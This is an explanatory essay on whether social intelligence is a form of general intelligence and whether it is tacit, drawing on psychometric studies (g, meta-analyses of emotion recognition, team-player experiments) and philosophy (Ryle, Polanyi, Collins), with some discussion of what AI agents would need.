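# Social intelligence as a form of general intelligence, and whether it is tacit or deliberate

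## The question and its terms

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and to deal with them effectively. The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920), in the magazine article *Intelligence and Its Uses*, distinguished it from skill with machines and skill with ideas. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether it is separate and how to measure it. The question has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because a system that writes good software might be unable to handle a suspicious client or a divided committee. Opinions differ on how much that inability would limit it.

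An office case illustrates most of the disagreement. A manager wants her firm to close a warehouse, and she and four colleagues will vote on the plan on Thursday. On Monday morning she chats with one of them, who has backed the plan so far. He is friendly and raises no objection, but she leaves sure that he will vote against it. That afternoon she has coffee with another colleague, who is undecided. She talks mostly about his department's trouble with late deliveries, and he offers her his vote before they finish. The plan passes by three votes to two, with the friendly colleague against. When someone asks her afterwards how she knew he would oppose it, she can only answer that something was off. She also cannot say why she talked about deliveries, except that it seemed natural.

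People use cases like this to support three claims:

- **Social ability is intelligence.** The manager worked out what someone would do and found a way to the result she wanted, and that is the sort of thing intelligence is for.
- **Social ability is tacit.** She did it without being able to say how.
- **An AI would need social ability at expert level to get things done among people.** Decisions in firms and governments go through votes, favours and trust, so a system with no feel for them would get nowhere.

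The story alone proves little. It doesn't show how often the manager's hunches are wrong, and people tend to retell the ones that were right. She could not say what she noticed, but a patient observer with a recording might have been able to. She also succeeded in a committee of people who had known one another for years, which is far from showing what a machine would need.

### Why the claims are independent

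A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. An economist, for example, might think that dealing with people is ordinary reasoning about incentives. She would count social ability as intelligence, since the manager was solving a problem much like any other. She would deny that it is tacit, because the manager could have reconstructed her reasoning with an hour and a notebook (the colleague's budget depends on the warehouse, and he had stopped saying "we"), even though the manager never needed to. She also would not believe that an AI must have the skill at expert level, since a system that offers low prices, keeps its contracts and answers within a second will find people willing to deal with it, however clumsy its manner.

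A drama teacher might accept only the claim that social ability is tacit. He has watched actors take command of a room and then talk nonsense about how they did it. He thinks this ability, like a good ear or a steady hand, comes from temperament and practice and has nothing to do with intelligence. He also thinks offices run on forms and deadlines, which a machine can handle without any feel for the people involved.

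A retired diplomat could believe that an AI would need social intelligence without believing that it is tacit or a form of general intelligence. In her experience, nothing important gets through a ministry unless somebody has judged correctly whom to approach, in what order, and what each of them can concede. Without that judgement, an AI's proposals would stall in committee. But she regards the judgement as a craft with rules, which she wrote down for her juniors and which they learned by reading. She also regards it as professional knowledge, like a tax lawyer's, which people of middling intelligence often have and brilliant people often lack.

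These positions are all coherent, so an argument for one claim does not establish the others. In practice the claims tend to be made together. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a question-and-answer page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes two of them within a few lines. The first is that charisma results from processes in the brain and so is part of intelligence in the book's sense. The second is that some of those processes are unconscious, so charismatic people do not necessarily control the behaviour that makes them charismatic. Neither point implies that an AI would need charisma. The inference from "nobody can state this skill" to "no machine could acquire it" needs a further premise, that a learner can pick up only what somebody has stated. The manager seems to be a counterexample to that premise, since presumably nobody ever stated the skill to her.

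### Thorndike's definition

Thorndike was writing just after the First World War, when the American army had given intelligence tests to nearly two million recruits and employers hoped to use similar methods to place their staff. He thought that a person has varying amounts of different intelligences, and that examining three of them was enough for ordinary purposes. Mechanical intelligence deals with things such as a lathe, a boat or a storm. Abstract intelligence deals with ideas and symbols, such as words, formulae and legal decisions. He defined social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", or in other words "to act wisely in human relations".

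The definition has two halves, understanding people and acting well with them, and a person can be good at one without the other. Some people can see a quarrel coming and still make it worse. A salesman with a memorised pitch may do well with most customers while understanding few of them. The manager used the first ability when she read her colleague in the corridor, and the second over coffee. A test in which people look at photographs and say who is worried would measure understanding but not action. Thorndike considered such a test, but doubted that pictures could safely stand in for real people. He believed that social intelligence "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory" because it needs live people to respond to, time to adjust to them, and the use of face, voice and gesture.

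"Effectively" is a safer word than "wisely", which could be mistaken for praise. Thorndike remarked that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man, so a swindler can have plenty of social intelligence in his sense.

Thorndike also limited social intelligence to dealings with actual persons "before one's eyes", a limit that later discussion often blurs. He classed reasoning about general facts about people, as in history or sociology, as abstract intelligence. By that standard, a historian who writes shrewdly about court intrigue has not yet shown social intelligence. Thorndike would also have classed as abstract an AI system's ability to answer written questions about why a character in a story took offence. To show social intelligence, the system would have to deal with somebody who could take offence at it.

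### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

Whether social ability is part of general intelligence depends on which of two quite different things the phrase refers to.

Psychologists who study mental tests usually use "general intelligence" to mean the general factor, or *g*, which accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different tests. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose that each pupil's mark in a subject has two parts, one due to *g*, which affects every subject, and one specific to that subject. If marks in French correlate 0.8 with *g*, marks in mathematics correlate 0.7 with it, and the subject-specific parts are unrelated, then marks in French and mathematics will correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with each other. Statisticians start from the correlations among subjects and work back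 to a factor that could have produced them.

The idea comes from Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904). At a preparatory school, he compared pupils' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell musical tones apart. Every pair of these correlated positively, from 0.40 to 0.83, and he attributed the pattern to a common function that some abilities drew on more than others. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that musical talent correlated 0.70 with general intelligence. The square of that figure, 0.49, is the share of the differences in musical talent that he credited to the common function, which left roughly half for something specific to music. The school's best musician was far from the top intellectually, but Spearman saw no contradiction, because a correlation describes a tendency and even predicts how often people will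 depart from it. For the same reason, one socially skilled person with poor test scores would not show that social ability is unrelated to *g*.

Writers on AI usually mean something else, which can go by the name of general capability: the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. The standard wording comes from two AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, for whom intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts towards a goal, whether person, animal or program. The pair had used the same definition in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where they allowed that some students of intelligence would object to it. (One objection is that it seems to make the most powerful person alive the most intelligent, a difficulty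 that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) raises in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*.)

Of the two notions, *g* is the one that describes differences among the members of a group. An IQ score likewise ranks a person against other people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, rejected such a relative measure for machines because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the group would change with every advance in technology. *General intelligence*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates the difference with an analogy. Someone who wants to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air at all, and would gain little from discovering a "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeons turn faster than others.

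An ability can contribute to general capability without correlating with *g*. Suppose that all adults were exactly equally good at telling from a voice whether a speaker was angry. Scores on that ability would not vary, so they could not correlate with *g* or anything else. Yet a person who lost the ability would be much less able to get what she wanted from other people, and her general capability would fall.

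Disputes about social ability go wrong when people switch between these meanings. One person observes that physicists do not win elections and concludes that charm lies outside intelligence. Another replies, as *Isn't intelligence overrated?* does, that charisma also comes from the brain. Both could be right, because the first is talking about which abilities vary together among people, and the second about what human brains can do that mouse brains cannot.

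The confusion does more harm when the subject is AI. The correlations behind *g* come from human beings, who share a kind of brain and, broadly, a kind of childhood, so they don't show that a system with superb mathematics will soon be superb with people too. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even if IQ scores go with wider abilities in humans, a language model's high score doesn't justify assuming it has those abilities. Likewise, the fact that many brilliant physicists would make poor campaign managers doesn't show that an AI system that excels at physics would be bad at running a campaign.

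The claim that social ability is intelligence is close to true by definition under the capability meaning, because offices, courts and families are environments where people pursue goals, and whoever succeeds there has some of that capability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that any way of weighting all possible goals and environments into a single scale is arbitrary. If they are right, how much social ability counts towards general capability depends partly on how much of an agent's work involves people. Under the *g* meaning, the claim is empirical, and tests could support or undermine it.

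For AI, the more interesting question is whether success with people depends on the same mental work as success with everything else. *General intelligence* leans toward the view that very different tasks share more underlying work than they appear to. It also allows that a mind could be general and still lack the specialized abilities that humans evolved for outwitting one another. No definition rules out such a system, which would be broadly capable but bad at social maneuvering.

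### Tacit, deliberate and automatic

A skill is tacit when the person who has it cannot fully state what guides their performance. A manager's skill at reading a colleague is tacit if she can say that he seemed off but not what made him seem so. Writers also use the word in stronger senses, the strongest of which covers only knowledge that nobody could ever put into words.

A person does something deliberately when she does it by conscious, step-by-step reasoning that she could report. The manager's choice of whom to have coffee with would have been deliberate if she had written down the committee members' names, noted what each of them wanted and picked the one she was most likely to win over.

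A process is automatic when it happens quickly and unintentionally and takes little attention. Most people recognise a parent's voice on the telephone this way, and could not decide to hear it as a stranger's.

"Automatic" describes how a process runs, while "tacit" describes what the person can say about it. An experienced driver brakes at a red light automatically but can state the rule. An editor may spend an hour concentrating on the choice between two openings for a novel and finish with a firm preference that she cannot explain. So a finding that people judge one another quickly does not show that they judge tacitly. A single performance can also combine tacit and deliberate parts. The manager may have sensed the coming "no" without knowing how and then planned her afternoon carefully.

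Theory of mind is the attribution of beliefs, wants and intentions to others to explain and predict what they do. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence, Social* describes it as a capacity to understand that other people's mental states may differ from one's own, and notes that research on autism has linked it closely to social intelligence. It belongs to the part of Thorndike's definition that concerns understanding people, and a person may exercise it by instinct or by deliberate reasoning.

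### The terms for AI systems

A language model is an AI system that has learned to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, messages or software over many steps.

The claim about what an AI would need mainly concerns agents, because an agent can itself send the message that annoys the finance director, while a system that only answers questions leaves the sending to someone else. The claim also sets a high bar, since expert-level social judgement means judging people as well as experienced negotiators, managers or politicians do. An agent that lacked it could arrange the warehouse meeting, circulate the figures and send everyone a polite reminder, yet have no idea that the friendly colleague was about to vote no.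 An institution is an organisation or standing set of rules, such as a firm, a court or a ministry, that assigns authority and roles.

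## Whether social ability belongs to general intelligence

### The argument from the brain

People who doubt that intelligence matters much sometimes point out that nerds do not run the world. According to *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, the doubters have taken their idea of intelligence from films, in which the clever character is good at chess and has no charm. With its unstated step filled in, the reply to them runs:

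1. Charisma results from processes in the brain.
2. In the debate about AI, "intelligence" means whatever separates human brains from mouse brains.
3. Charisma is part of what separates them.
4. Therefore charisma is part of intelligence.

The first premise, that charisma comes from the brain, is true but gives the argument little support, because the brain also controls breathing, and nobody calls breathing intelligent. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is mostly right, since mice have no comparable ability to move a crowd. Some of what makes a person charismatic lies outside the brain, such as height or a deep voice, and some depends on the audience, because a preacher who excites one congregation may bore the next. The rest consists of finding the words, timing them and sensing how the audience is responding, all of which require a human brain.

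The second premise is true by stipulation, but it defines intelligence so widely that belonging to it means little. The definition also covers the abilities that took people to the moon and the ability to aim a rifle. Using the same word for charisma and engineering gives no reason to expect that a machine with one will have the other. *Isn't intelligence overrated?* describes its subject as "the whole package", which could mislead a reader into thinking that these abilities arrive together, when that depends on how minds work.

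Evolution offers one reason to think social ability might belong to general intelligence. The psychologist William von Hippel, interviewed in Harvard Business Review's *Fast Thinkers Are More Charismatic*, mentions the view that the human brain evolved to cope with a complex social environment. On that view, many of the abilities people now use on abstract problems began as ways of dealing with one another, so engineers and orators use many of the same abilities. However, this is a conjecture about how humans acquired their abilities. At least some abstract skills can arise in other ways, since a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without having evolved to deal with others.

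### The Stalin objection

The other definition common in writing on AI, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, also includes social ability. Patel thinks this definition is far too broad. When he offered a version of it in conversation, the other person asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. By that standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, which is not what people mean by superintelligence.

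An obvious reply is that the definition concerns an ability, while power is an outcome, and that it covers many environments, while a dictator has shown what he can do in one. But how he scores across many environments depends on how they are weighted. Suppose we score people from 0 to 1 on how well they achieve their goals in four settings. The dictator gets 0.9 in the politics of his own party and 0.2 in each of the other three. If the settings count equally, he averages 0.375, less than somebody who gets 0.5 in all four. If party politics gets a weight of 0.6 and the rest share the remaining 0.4, he scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.5. The reply is therefore open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that any such weighting is arbitrary.

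Another reply is that power can come from luck or inherited position. A king's son may command armies without any ability, and if a thousand equally able people compete for one throne, the winner's power is not evidence that he was abler than the other 999. A fair comparison would give everyone the same starting resources and let them try many times. This reply works better for heirs than for Stalin, a cobbler's son who outmanoeuvred rivals with better starting positions. He was surely lucky as well, but he also had some skill at acquiring allies and isolating opponents. The goal-based definition counts that skill as intelligence, which is not absurd, because the definition does not require inferring a person's intelligence directly from the size of his army.

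Patel also observes that physicists are not running the world, and suspects that extreme power correlates less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. But even a strong correlation would leave most brilliant people out of power. If power and IQ correlated at 0.5, someone five standard deviations above average in power would have an expected IQ only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 standard deviations above average, or in the high 130s. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and equals 15 points on most IQ scales.) In a country of fifty million adults, about 300,000 people would score higher. A reader commenting on the essay makes the point more simply by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

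Another of Patel's points doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. Developers make AI systems smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees no strong link between that and gaining power, which he thinks rests on authority and trust. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum crosspost of Patel's piece replied that an AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. The two claims are compatible, because Patel's is about what current training tends to produce and the commenter's is about what some training could produce.

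### Gardner's interpersonal intelligence

The psychologist Howard Gardner treats the ability to deal with other people as a separate intelligence, which he calls interpersonal, rather than as part of a general one. His theory of multiple intelligences also includes linguistic, logical-mathematical and musical intelligence, among others, and it distinguishes interpersonal intelligence from intrapersonal intelligence, the understanding of oneself.

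The separation is plausible because some people have uneven profiles, which would be puzzling if all these abilities were one. In *The Case of Donald Trump*, Gardner (2024) supposes that Trump would do well on IQ tests and credits him with exceptional interpersonal intelligence, without which he could not hold crowds or bargain successfully, but finds little evidence that he understands himself. Gardner contrasts him with Adlai Stevenson, who was very introspective and lost both times he ran for president as the Democratic candidate.

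If the abilities were distinct but correlated, uneven profiles would still be common, and so less puzzling. The profiles therefore count against a single all-purpose ability but do not show that interpersonal skill is unrelated to *g*. Gardner's evidence is also circular, because he infers interpersonal intelligence from the success it is supposed to explain. The opening post of *Social intelligence, education, & the workplace*, a web forum thread, treats social intelligence as whatever advances a career without improving the work. A commenter objected that good looks or conscientiousness might explain the advancement. Gardner acknowledges a similar problem when he concedes that cognitive psychology alone cannot account for Trump's success, and that the explanation must include personality and the voters' own motives.

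To get out of the circle, researchers have to measure social ability separately from success and then compare it with other abilities.

### How a general factor emerges from test scores

In the school example from the previous section, French correlated 0.8 with *g* and mathematics 0.7, so the two subjects correlated 0.56 with each other. To work backwards from such correlations to *g*, a statistician needs at least three subjects. Suppose that a third subject, drawing, correlates 0.48 with French and 0.42 with mathematics. If a single factor lies behind all three correlations, each of them is the product of two subjects' correlations with the factor, known as their loadings. Multiplying French's two correlations and dividing by the remaining one cancels out everything except French:

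0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

This is the square of French's loading, so the loading is 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for mathematics and 0.6 for drawing. With dozens of tests, the products never fit exactly, so a computer looks for the loadings that fit best.

A test of reading faces might correlate 0.24 with French, 0.21 with mathematics and 0.18 with drawing. Its loading on *g* would then be 0.3, so it would share a little with the school subjects. If a test of reading voices also had a loading of 0.3, and *g* were all that the two social tests had in common, they would correlate at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they correlated at 0.40 instead, they would have to share something that the school subjects lack.

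A social ability can be part of general intelligence and still be distinct from it. The model that most intelligence researchers now use, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, has general intelligence (*g*) at the top, 10 to 15 broad abilities such as visual processing on a second level, and specific tasks at the bottom. A social ability could turn out to be the same thing as *g*, unrelated to it, or one of the broad abilities on the second level.

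### Why the early tests failed

The first tests of social intelligence seemed to measure little except *g*. Murphy and Hall (2010) recount in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* that the George Washington Social Intelligence Test of 1926 and several successors all correlated substantially with general intelligence, although their designers had meant to measure something else. These tests relied on reasoning about typical or appropriate behaviour. In the Chapin Social Insight Test, for example, people read a description of a social situation and chose the most insightful of four interpretations. Careful readers with large vocabularies have an advantage on such a test, regardless of their social insight. The test also uses written descriptions instead of the live people Thorndike thought necessary.

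By the 1960s the psychologist Lee Cronbach had concluded that attempts to measure social intelligence were "fruitless". Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, quote him and describe how little research the field produced for decades. The early failures might show that social ability is just general intelligence applied to people, or only that written tests about people measure the same abilities as other written tests.

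### Intelligence and accuracy in reading people

Later researchers turned to photographs, voices and film. Murphy and Hall collected studies in which people judged the emotions, intentions or personalities of strangers they could see or hear, and excluded tests that used written descriptions. Across 38 samples with 2,988 people, accuracy correlated 0.19 with intelligence. Correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.12 to 0.50, no more variation than chance would produce.

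A correlation of 0.19 is small. Intelligence is associated with less than 4 per cent of the variance in accuracy (0.19 squared is 0.036). Murphy and Hall consider several explanations for the link. Attention helps on both kinds of test. Quick perception may also help on both, or intelligent people may learn more from everyday experience about what a tone of voice means. Murphy and Hall cannot determine from their data which explanation is correct.

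In *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence*, Schlegel, Palese and colleagues (2020) found the same figure, 0.19, from 133 samples. Murphy and Hall were both co-authors, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive. The two analyses differ in their details. Murphy and Hall had found a weaker link when people both saw and heard the stranger than when they only heard the voice, and thought that one much-used test might be responsible. Schlegel and colleagues found a stronger link for tests combining face, voice and body than for still pictures. They also found that recognising emotions was unrelated to school achievement, but was related to memory, spatial ability and mental speed to a similar degree.

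The link was stronger with more reliable tests, as one would expect. Reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how closely people's scores would match their scores on an equivalent version of the same test. Random error blurs any correlation, and the standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. Suppose that a social test with a reliability of 0.6 and an IQ test with a reliability of 0.9 correlate at 0.20:

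0.20 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.20 ÷ 0.735 ≈ 0.27

The reliability of 0.6 is realistic. Bryan and Mayer report an average of 0.63 for tests of social intelligence, although individual tests ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. At the bottom of that range the correction can mislead, because a reliability of 0.10 would turn the same 0.20 into 0.67. The correction also removes only random error. If a test meant to measure insight consistently measures vocabulary, the correction will give a more precise estimate of the correlation with vocabulary.

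Better tests might raise the figure well beyond 0.27. *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability* (Connolly, Lefevre and colleagues) measured emotion recognition through several senses and found a correlation of 0.55 with general intelligence. Unreliable tests alone can't explain the difference, since an observed 0.20 would correct to 0.55 only if the social test had a reliability of about 0.15. Perhaps recognising emotions across face, body and voice relies more on the kind of processing that IQ tests use. The same study found no relation between intelligence and the ability to identify faces, or a broader factor called "social *g*". So the answer depends a good deal on which social ability researchers measure.

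### A people factor below the general one

Bryan and Mayer examined whether social abilities belong together on the second level, using 87 studies with 24,627 participants. They sorted mental abilities by subject matter. People-centred abilities were social intelligence, emotional intelligence (reasoning about emotions) and personal intelligence (reasoning about personality). Thing-centred abilities included number, space and abstract patterns. Verbal abilities went into a mixed group because words concern both people and things. The average correlations, corrected for unreliable tests, were as follows.

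| | People-centred | Mixed | Thing-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People-centred** | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| **Mixed** | | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| **Thing-centred** | | | 0.74 |

The 0.29 in the corner is close to the corrected 0.27 above. It is positive, so people who reason well about numbers and shapes tend to reason a little better about people too. But a single factor cannot explain all the correlations in the table. For two thing-centred abilities to correlate at 0.74, each would need a loading of about 0.86 on that factor. The people-centred abilities would then need loadings of about 0.34 to correlate with them at 0.29. With loadings that low, two people-centred abilities should correlate at about 0.11, but they correlate at 0.43.

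The extra correlation may not come from a special ability with people, because *g* could explain all of the 0.43. People-centred abilities would then have loadings of about 0.66, and the thing-centred ones would be the group with something extra in common. These averages therefore put the loading of a typical people-centred ability between 0.34 and 0.66, so *g* accounts for between 11 and 43 per cent of the differences between people in that ability. The calculation is rough because the averages come from different sets of studies, but even at the top of the range, more than half of the differences come from something else.

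The evidence is weakest for social intelligence itself. Tests of it correlated at only 0.33 with one another and 0.23 with tests of emotional intelligence, which is no higher than their correlation with thing-centred abilities. When Bryan and Mayer looked for factors in their data, social intelligence grouped with reading and writing, much as Cronbach might have predicted. But the evidence for this grouping is thin, because the 0.78 correlation behind it came from a single reported result.

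Emotional intelligence has a better claim to a place on the second level. In *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) compared several statistical models of how emotional and other abilities fit together. They proposed adding emotional intelligence to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model at a similar level to visual processing. Their evidence came from one test battery, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). *Emotional Intelligence as a Second Stratum Factor* notes that relying on a single battery makes it hard to tell whether a result reflects the ability or the test. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019) published that work as *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*. They gave different tests to 830 people and again found support for a hierarchy of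 emotional abilities.

*Overemphasized “g”* describes a more awkward problem with the scoring. In one MSCEIT task, people look at a face and rate how strongly it shows each of five emotions. Scorers commonly base the right answer on other test-takers' ratings, so someone who noticed a trace of contempt that most people missed would lose points. Such a test can identify people who read faces unusually badly, but it may be unable to identify experts.

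How strongly emotional intelligence correlates with other abilities is also unsettled. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, which concerns a newer version of the battery, gives an expected correlation of around 0.60 with other broad abilities, after adjustment within a factor model. Bryan and Mayer's average correlations with thing-centred abilities are between 0.17 and 0.29. Part of the gap probably arises because a factor model removes random error and whatever is specific to each test.

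### Charm and teamwork

Almost all of this evidence concerns understanding people, which is half of Thorndike's definition. Far fewer studies measure the other half, which is how well people act on others.

Von Hippel and his colleagues tried to measure charisma by asking people's friends to rate how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*, 417 participants in two studies took intelligence and personality tests and answered 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. Participants who answered faster got higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for IQ and personality. Von Hippel told Harvard Business Review that the fast participants named a gem in 400 milliseconds while the slow ones took more than 900, and that IQ did not predict charisma once he controlled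 for speed.

This does not show that charisma is unrelated to *g*. Von Hippel calls mental speed one of the most reliable predictors of IQ, so controlling for speed also removes part of *g*. The charisma scale also favoured his hypothesis, since rating someone as "quick-witted" is close to rating how fast they think. His unexpected result may be more informative. Speed did not predict how well people handled conflict or interpreted others' feelings, even when the second study used a longer list of questions. Someone can evidently be charismatic without having the other social skills a manager needs.

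Ratings by friends can be biased because friends like each other. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) measured team performance instead. They tested people individually, randomly assigned each person to several teams, and compared each team's score with the score predicted from its members' individual results. Suppose Anna's three teams are predicted to score 50, 60 and 55, but actually score 54, 63 and 59. A helpful teammate might explain one of these surpluses, but if Anna's teams keep exceeding their predictions as her teammates change, she is the likely cause. The teams did three tasks, involving optimisation, memory and shapes, with a cryptography task as a further check.

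Weidmann and Deming found that some people consistently raised their teams' scores. These "team players" scored higher on an established test of social intelligence but did not differ from others in IQ, personality, education or gender. Social skill, measured by combining the test scores with the team-player effect, improved team performance about as much as IQ did. They also found suggestive evidence that team players got their teammates to try harder.

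The lack of a link with IQ is partly a product of the method. The predictions already accounted for each person's skill at the tasks, and IQ presumably contributes to that skill, so much of its influence was removed before anyone looked for team players. The link with the social test is stronger evidence, because the method did not guarantee it. The experiments also count against the forum thread's idea that social intelligence advances careers without improving the work, since it did improve the work of these teams.

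Skill with people is also distinct from a liking for manipulating them. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relation between intelligence and psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism. However, those are personality traits, and a person may enjoy manipulating others but be bad at it.

### What a modest correlation settles

If "general intelligence" means *g*, a corrected correlation of about 0.27 suggests that the ability to read people belongs with other mental abilities, but is less closely related to *g* than most of them are. People with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would be expected to score 0.54 standard deviations above average at reading others (0.27 × 2). If both abilities follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, about three in ten of these people would still read others worse than the average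 person does.

The same correlation cannot establish that social ability is a single thing, because tests of social ability agree too poorly with one another and most of them leave out action. It also doesn't show that intelligence causes the accuracy, since attention or motivation on the day might raise both scores. Two thirds of the studies in Bryan and Mayer's analysis used college students, whose range of ability is narrower than the public's, which usually makes correlations smaller.

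If "general intelligence" means general capability, how much social ability adds to what an agent can achieve matters much more than the size of the correlation. Weidmann and Deming's result is better evidence here than any of the meta-analyses because it measures a contribution to performance. But it comes from short tasks, such as memorising a list together, among people who had no history of office politics with one another, no budget to fight over and no hidden opposition to a shared decision.

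## What makes a skill tacit

People who call social skill tacit often mean several things at once. According to *The Power of Two*, the Association for Psychological Science's review of Daniel Goleman's book *Social Intelligence*, many building blocks of social intelligence work "at breakneck speed outside of language and awareness". Speed, wordlessness and lack of awareness are different properties. The review also mentions schools that train pupils in empathy and self-awareness, so teachers can apparently teach some of these skills in lessons.

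### Four properties that can come apart

Strictly speaking, a skill is tacit if the person who has it cannot state what guides her. She may also use it without paying attention or intending to, or have learned it without being taught, but a skill can be tacit without any of these. For example, a wine taster may have had years of lessons and concentrate hard on the glass, yet be unable to say how she knows the vintage.

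The manager who sensed that her friendly colleague would vote against the warehouse plan seems to have all four properties, but any of them could be missing.

Someone who, when asked casually, can say only that something was off may be able to explain more under careful questioning. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Interviewers then took them through particular cases and drew out a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme on them.

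A similar interview about a dozen past votes might get the manager to list cues, such as that a person agreed too fast or asked nothing about dates. Somebody would have to check the list, because people are often wrong about why they judged as they did. One check is to show her recordings of new conversations and see whether the cues on her list predict her judgements better than an outsider's guesses do. If they do, she can state at least some of what guides her.

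An outsider can sometimes find the rule behind a judgement when the person making it cannot. Kahneman and Klein recount a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's decisions, with a weight for each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they were consistent from one case to the next. So a judgement that someone cannot explain may still be close to a short formula.

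Whether a skill uses attention is easier to test. The manager could hold a seven-digit number in her head while she chats. If her guesses about votes get worse, reading her colleagues uses some of her attention, even if it feels effortless.

An experimenter could test intention by letting her talk to several people about the warehouse and then asking, without warning, how each will vote. If she does well only when she knows the question is coming, her judgement depends on intending to make it.

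Evidence of whether she was taught the skill has to come from her own history. An old boss might remember telling her to watch for people who stop saying "we", even if she has forgotten the advice and kept the habit. A course that teaches the skill to new managers would not show whether she was taught it, since people often pick up on their own what others learn in class.

### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that skill cannot always consist of following instructions. He was attacking the view that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for it. His argument runs:

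1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires the person first to consider a rule, and to do so intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly, since they may choose the wrong rule or misapply the right one.
3. To consider the rule intelligently, the person must therefore first consider another rule, and before that another, without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series, yet people do act intelligently.
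5. So some intelligent acts do not require the person to consider a rule first.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, illustrates the regress with an instruction that involves a screw. To follow it, a person has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If that knowledge were also a set of instructions, the person would need to know how to apply those too. Similarly, even if the manager's old boss had told her that people who are about to oppose a plan stop saying "we", she would still have to see that the missing "we" matters when her colleague discusses the warehouse but not when he discusses his holiday.

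The argument is sound, but it shows only that some skills work without consulting rules first. It doesn't show that reading colleagues is one of those skills, or that nobody could write the rule down. Ryle also distinguished skill from blind habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes him as saying that the exercises of know-how are "observances of rules or canons or the application of criteria". A skilled person gets things right by some standard and adjusts when they go wrong, which a reflex does not do.

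Some later philosophers reply that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing the fact that a certain method is a way to ride one, and that a rider can know this without rehearsing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, anyone who brings in inner states of this kind begs the question against Ryle. The dispute leaves open what social skill relies on in practice. *Tacit knowledge* (2009), a post on the blog Understanding Society, asks whether someone who gets through a formal dinner or an angry union-hall argument relies on a set of beliefs about how people behave or on something more like a rough map. It considers the map more plausible. Ryle's regress argument can't decide between them, because a person may hold beliefs that she never stops to consult.

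### Polanyi and Collins on what people cannot tell

The best-known phrase about tacit knowledge, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His main example was that we can recognise a face among a million but usually cannot tell how. Another of his examples, quoted in the Cisco blog post *Tacit Knowledge*, was social: we recognise moods in a face without being able to tell how.

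The slogan is true, but it defines tacit knowledge by what it is not. *Tacit knowledge* (2020) points out that what counts as tacit then depends on what counts as telling. A witness who can't describe a thief's face may still pick out the right nose and chin from a tray of pictures. If pointing counts as telling, less of her knowledge was tacit than it first appeared.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins separates three kinds of tacit knowledge by why people fail to put them into words. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do, and individuals draw on it by living in that society.

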